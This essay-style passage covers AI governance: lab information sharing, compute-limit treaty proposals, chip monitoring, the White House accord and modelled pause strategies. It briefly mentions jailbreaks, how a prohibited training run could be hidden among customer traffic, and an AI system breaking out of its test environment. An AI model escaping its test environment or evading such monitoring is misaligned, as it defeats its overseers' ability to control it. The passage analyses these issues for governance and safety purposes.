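Much of the existing cooperation between labs belongs in the first two rows. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and safety protocols.

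Information about jailbreaks suits this kind of exchange. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards, both can block it without making Claude any better at tasks such as programming. Information about dangerous capabilities is riskier to share, because a lab that warns its rivals about what its new model can do also reveals how far its research has progressed.

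According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets recipients use the information only for purposes related to safety and security, such as improving defences and designing tests. One permitted purpose is generating training data to fix known safety gaps. A lab that learned a generally useful training trick this way couldn't unlearn it, and its rivals would struggle to prove where the trick came from. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces the restriction.

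The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms but doesn't publish figures showing how large they are. It also acknowledges that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

Unlike voluntary sharing, incident reporting is usually required by law or agreement, goes to a public authority, and covers only events that meet a set definition. The Forum warns that the two can interfere with each other. If telling competitors about a near miss obliges a lab to file a report with a regulator, the lab may tell nobody next time. The Forum therefore recommends keeping near misses in voluntary channels and requiring reports only for events that meet a clear threshold. Its members have an obvious interest in that recommendation, but aviation and nuclear power faced similar problems.

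In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings. Neither company had to share weights or reveal an unreleased model, and either could have ended the other's access at any time. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude that summer, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety tests could continue.

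A lab can pass such tests while keeping a stronger and less reliable model for its own use. Testers could examine that model only by working inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic, and the company might redact their most informative findings.

Capability findings are the hardest to share. Gan argues that labs would have little reason to race if they all published everything at once. But the leading lab would give up its lead, and it could never be sure that the others weren't holding something back.

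### Why limits attach to chips

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit usually known as MIRI, shows what a strict limit might involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its aim is to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they know how to do so safely, which might take decades. Its rules depend on how much computing a training run uses:

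| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without either |

The treaty's limits are low enough that they would prohibit a new training run on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

The coalition would find existing AI chips, keep track of new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would have several independent sources of evidence, including sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A state might falsify one source, but it would struggle to keep them all consistent.

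Counting chips isn't enough, however, because inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 1,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A tenth of a percent of those could complete a prohibited run in about 17 days. A secret project in an empty warehouse would have to buy chips and power that inspectors might notice, but a company that already runs a huge service could hide a prohibited run among its customers' requests.

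For this reason, monitoring under the proposal starts by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. That distinction becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. If a thousand copies of an existing model search for better training methods, the chips are only running a model, but the results could be what the treaty is meant to prevent.

Inspections can also leak sensitive information about the party being inspected. Scher and colleagues list this risk among the downsides of their plan, along with losing some benefits of AI, ending the American lead and possibly strengthening authoritarian governments. Counting a lab's chips reveals much less about its methods than inspecting its code does, which is another reason to prefer chip counts.

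### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on operations controls only one ingredient of capability, so if methods and data keep improving, a permitted training run produces a better model every year. Two estimates from earlier in this discussion differ widely on the rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, while Patel and Han's pretraining experiments imply a little less than twofold. The table extends both rates, along with the top of Ho and colleagues' plausible range.

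| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run at the 10²⁴ limit matches R1's training | Time until it matches a run of 10²⁶ with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 1.2 years |

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so at the middle rate, the limit would keep labs below this year's frontier for less than three years.

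The proposal lets coalition members lower the limit to compensate, but a lower limit is harder to enforce. At a sixfold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year. A month-long run that broke it would then need about 170 H100s instead of 1,000. After another year it would need fewer than 30, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building.

Because compute limits erode, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors can't enforce this ban by counting, because they can't find every copy of a training method. They would instead interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This again means monitoring a rival input, because a limited number of people can do this work, and each has colleagues who would notice if they stopped publishing and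 disappeared into a government laboratory.

Such a ban might slow the erosion a lot even if some people broke it. The estimates in the table come from years when labs could spend freely on experiments. Some methods also work much better at large scale, so researchers confined to small runs might never discover how useful they are.

It is easier to get around the limit by copying a model's abilities than by developing new ones. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so doing this with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins. Inspectors would catch it only if they also counted the training that had gone into the starting model. Anyone can already download such models, and a treaty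 that limits future training runs can't recall released weights such as Kimi K3's.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their plan soon, because the political will is missing. They believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that it could become less effective as AI improves.

### What rivals have agreed so far

The most prominent American agreement calls for monitoring and audits but does not limit compute or speed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they misbehave, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make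 an independent board committee responsible for the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". A few days later, the White House launched a task force that is supposed to investigate new AI risks and keep the United States ahead in the global race (Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*).

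Governments have done less with each other. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. An incident channel would be useful and would require little of either side, but the two governments have announced nothing close to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

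Gan used the model described earlier to estimate what the White House accord could achieve. The model again starts with three racing labs and an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so it can reduce the risk only by improving safety work.

Suppose audits lead every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%. The risk falls only to 53.6%, because the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under Gan's formulas. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of the gain. Labs race harder because more safety research makes each extra month of speed less dangerous, while being early is worth as much as before.

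| What the labs do | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race as before | 50% | 75% |
| Raise safety research to 25%, with no limit on speed | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows almost to a stop, and two respond as they like | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All follow a rule that delays the result by up to a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow the rule that suits them best jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

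These results probably exaggerate how much labs would speed up. A lab that uses 25% of its compute for safety and 75% for capabilities has no chips left to serve customers. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, but a real lab would soon run out of money without it. The only effect of audits in the model is to increase safety research. In practice, an auditor who discovers that an AI system has been breaking out of its test environment might prevent an accident without changing how anyone divides their compute. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

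Even if these objections are right, nothing in the accord reduces the reward for being first. If its audits were compulsory, every lab would do them, but each could still go as fast as it liked.

Limits on speed are harder to define than limits on chips because there is no agreed unit of speed. A benchmark can measure only the models a lab is willing to show. Gan's rule instead limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, but because compute keeps growing, the limit has to be severe to slow the race much. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the race only from 18 months to 22. To double the race to 36 months, the labs would have to cut the share to about 3.4%. An inspector would also need to tell capability research from safety research, and some work is both.

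Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include giving evaluators employee-like access to a lab and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the work of improving itself. The limit would be very hard to enforce without someone inside the lab.

### When one lab slows down alone

Amodei set out those principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would use it mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks very substantial for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's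 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the essay was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. The delay applies only to Anthropic, so its competitors can keep training.

Gan's model suggests that one lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because a lab with only one serious rival left gains slightly less from each month it speeds up. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three labs obeyed the same limit. A lab that cuts research to 10% achieves a similar share, 30%, of the reduction from a common 10% limit.

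The delay may still lower the chance that Anthropic itself causes an accident or has its weights stolen, and neither benefit depends on anyone else. The delay may also do little commercial harm. If three labs are level and one falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning drops from 33% to 31% under Gan's setting for how much the prize depends on being early. But if Anthropic's rivals use those six weeks to get further ahead, Anthropic will find it harder to justify the next delay to its investors.

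### Safety work that also improves products

Some safety research is also capability research. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop training from human feedback, which became a standard way of making chatbots useful. A lab might therefore reasonably fear that sharing its next safety method will help a rival build a better product.

In the earlier illustration with two labs, suppose a shared finding lowers the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and the sharer would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe. The sharer gains 5 units from the lower risk. If the finding also improves the rival's product by 3 units, the sharer loses 3*w*, where *w* is how much it minds each unit of the rival's progress. Sharing is worthwhile even at *w* = 1. If the finding improves the product by 20 units, the sharer loses 20*w* and should share only if *w* is below 0.25.

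An agreement can therefore start with information that has large safety benefits and few commercial benefits, and the Frontier Model Forum's three categories mostly fit that description. For methods that have both kinds of benefit, labs can exchange findings of similar value so that none gains an advantage. Gan worries that labs will speed up when safety research improves. In his model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. So even a shared method that leads labs to speed up leaves them safer than before.

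### Antitrust law

Competition law makes some of these agreements risky for companies. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to raise prices or restrict output, and a pact among labs to delay their next models resembles an agreement to restrict output. Regulators would have reason to be suspicious, because if three labs all postponed their next model by six months, each could keep charging for its current one without worrying that the others were about to overtake it.

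Fear of breaking the law affects even modest exchanges. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director told a US House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls matter for any attempt to include Chinese labs, because an exchange that raises no antitrust problem might still be an illegal transfer of technology. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings under the White House accord could also raise antitrust concerns.

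Antitrust law can allow some agreements between rivals, however. Under US Department of Justice guidance, the rule of reason applies to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. This rule weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but his model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless to customers.

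The most reliable solution is for a government to impose the limit. Labs that obey the same law haven't conspired with each other, and the law also binds a competitor that would have refused to join a voluntary agreement. OpenAI wants to pace the frontier too, according to Mowshowitz, so the two leading labs might both welcome a rule that they would be nervous about negotiating between themselves. But an American law doesn't bind a lab in China.

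### Rivals who catch up during a pause

Competitors can keep learning from a lab after it stops training, because its products stay on sale, its staff can still leave, and followers can go on collecting its models' answers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last longer, but they expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years.

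The risk a leader takes by pausing depends on how the follower is catching up. Suppose the leader pauses for six months and the follower is four months behind. If the follower can only copy, it draws level and then has nothing left to copy. If it also does its own research at the leader's old pace, it ends the pause two months ahead. A leader therefore has more to fear from a rival's training runs than from its distillation, and limits on chips address the greater danger even though they do little about copying.

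Copying could still make the period after a joint pause more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead chooses less safety. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests the opposite, since firms that start level can find it easier to keep safety in step with their progress than a leader whose progress is already far ahead of its safety. Nobody knows which would apply, and it probably depends on whether the pause leaves each side with a way to check what the other is doing.

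A leader can reduce leaks by guarding its weights, which was one purpose of Anthropic's delay, or by withdrawing its best models from sale. Withdrawing them would make a pause harder to verify, because rivals learn much of what they know about each other's progress from released products. An agreement that encourages labs to hide their models therefore needs inspectors to provide the information that rivals used to get from those products.

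People who take the danger equally seriously disagree about whether to pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

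Lifland's plan depends on the United States being able to tell whether China has accepted the deal or is only pretending to. The United States could watch for new data centres and the power lines that feed them, but it would find it much harder to know whether a few dozen researchers had found a method that made those data centres unnecessary.
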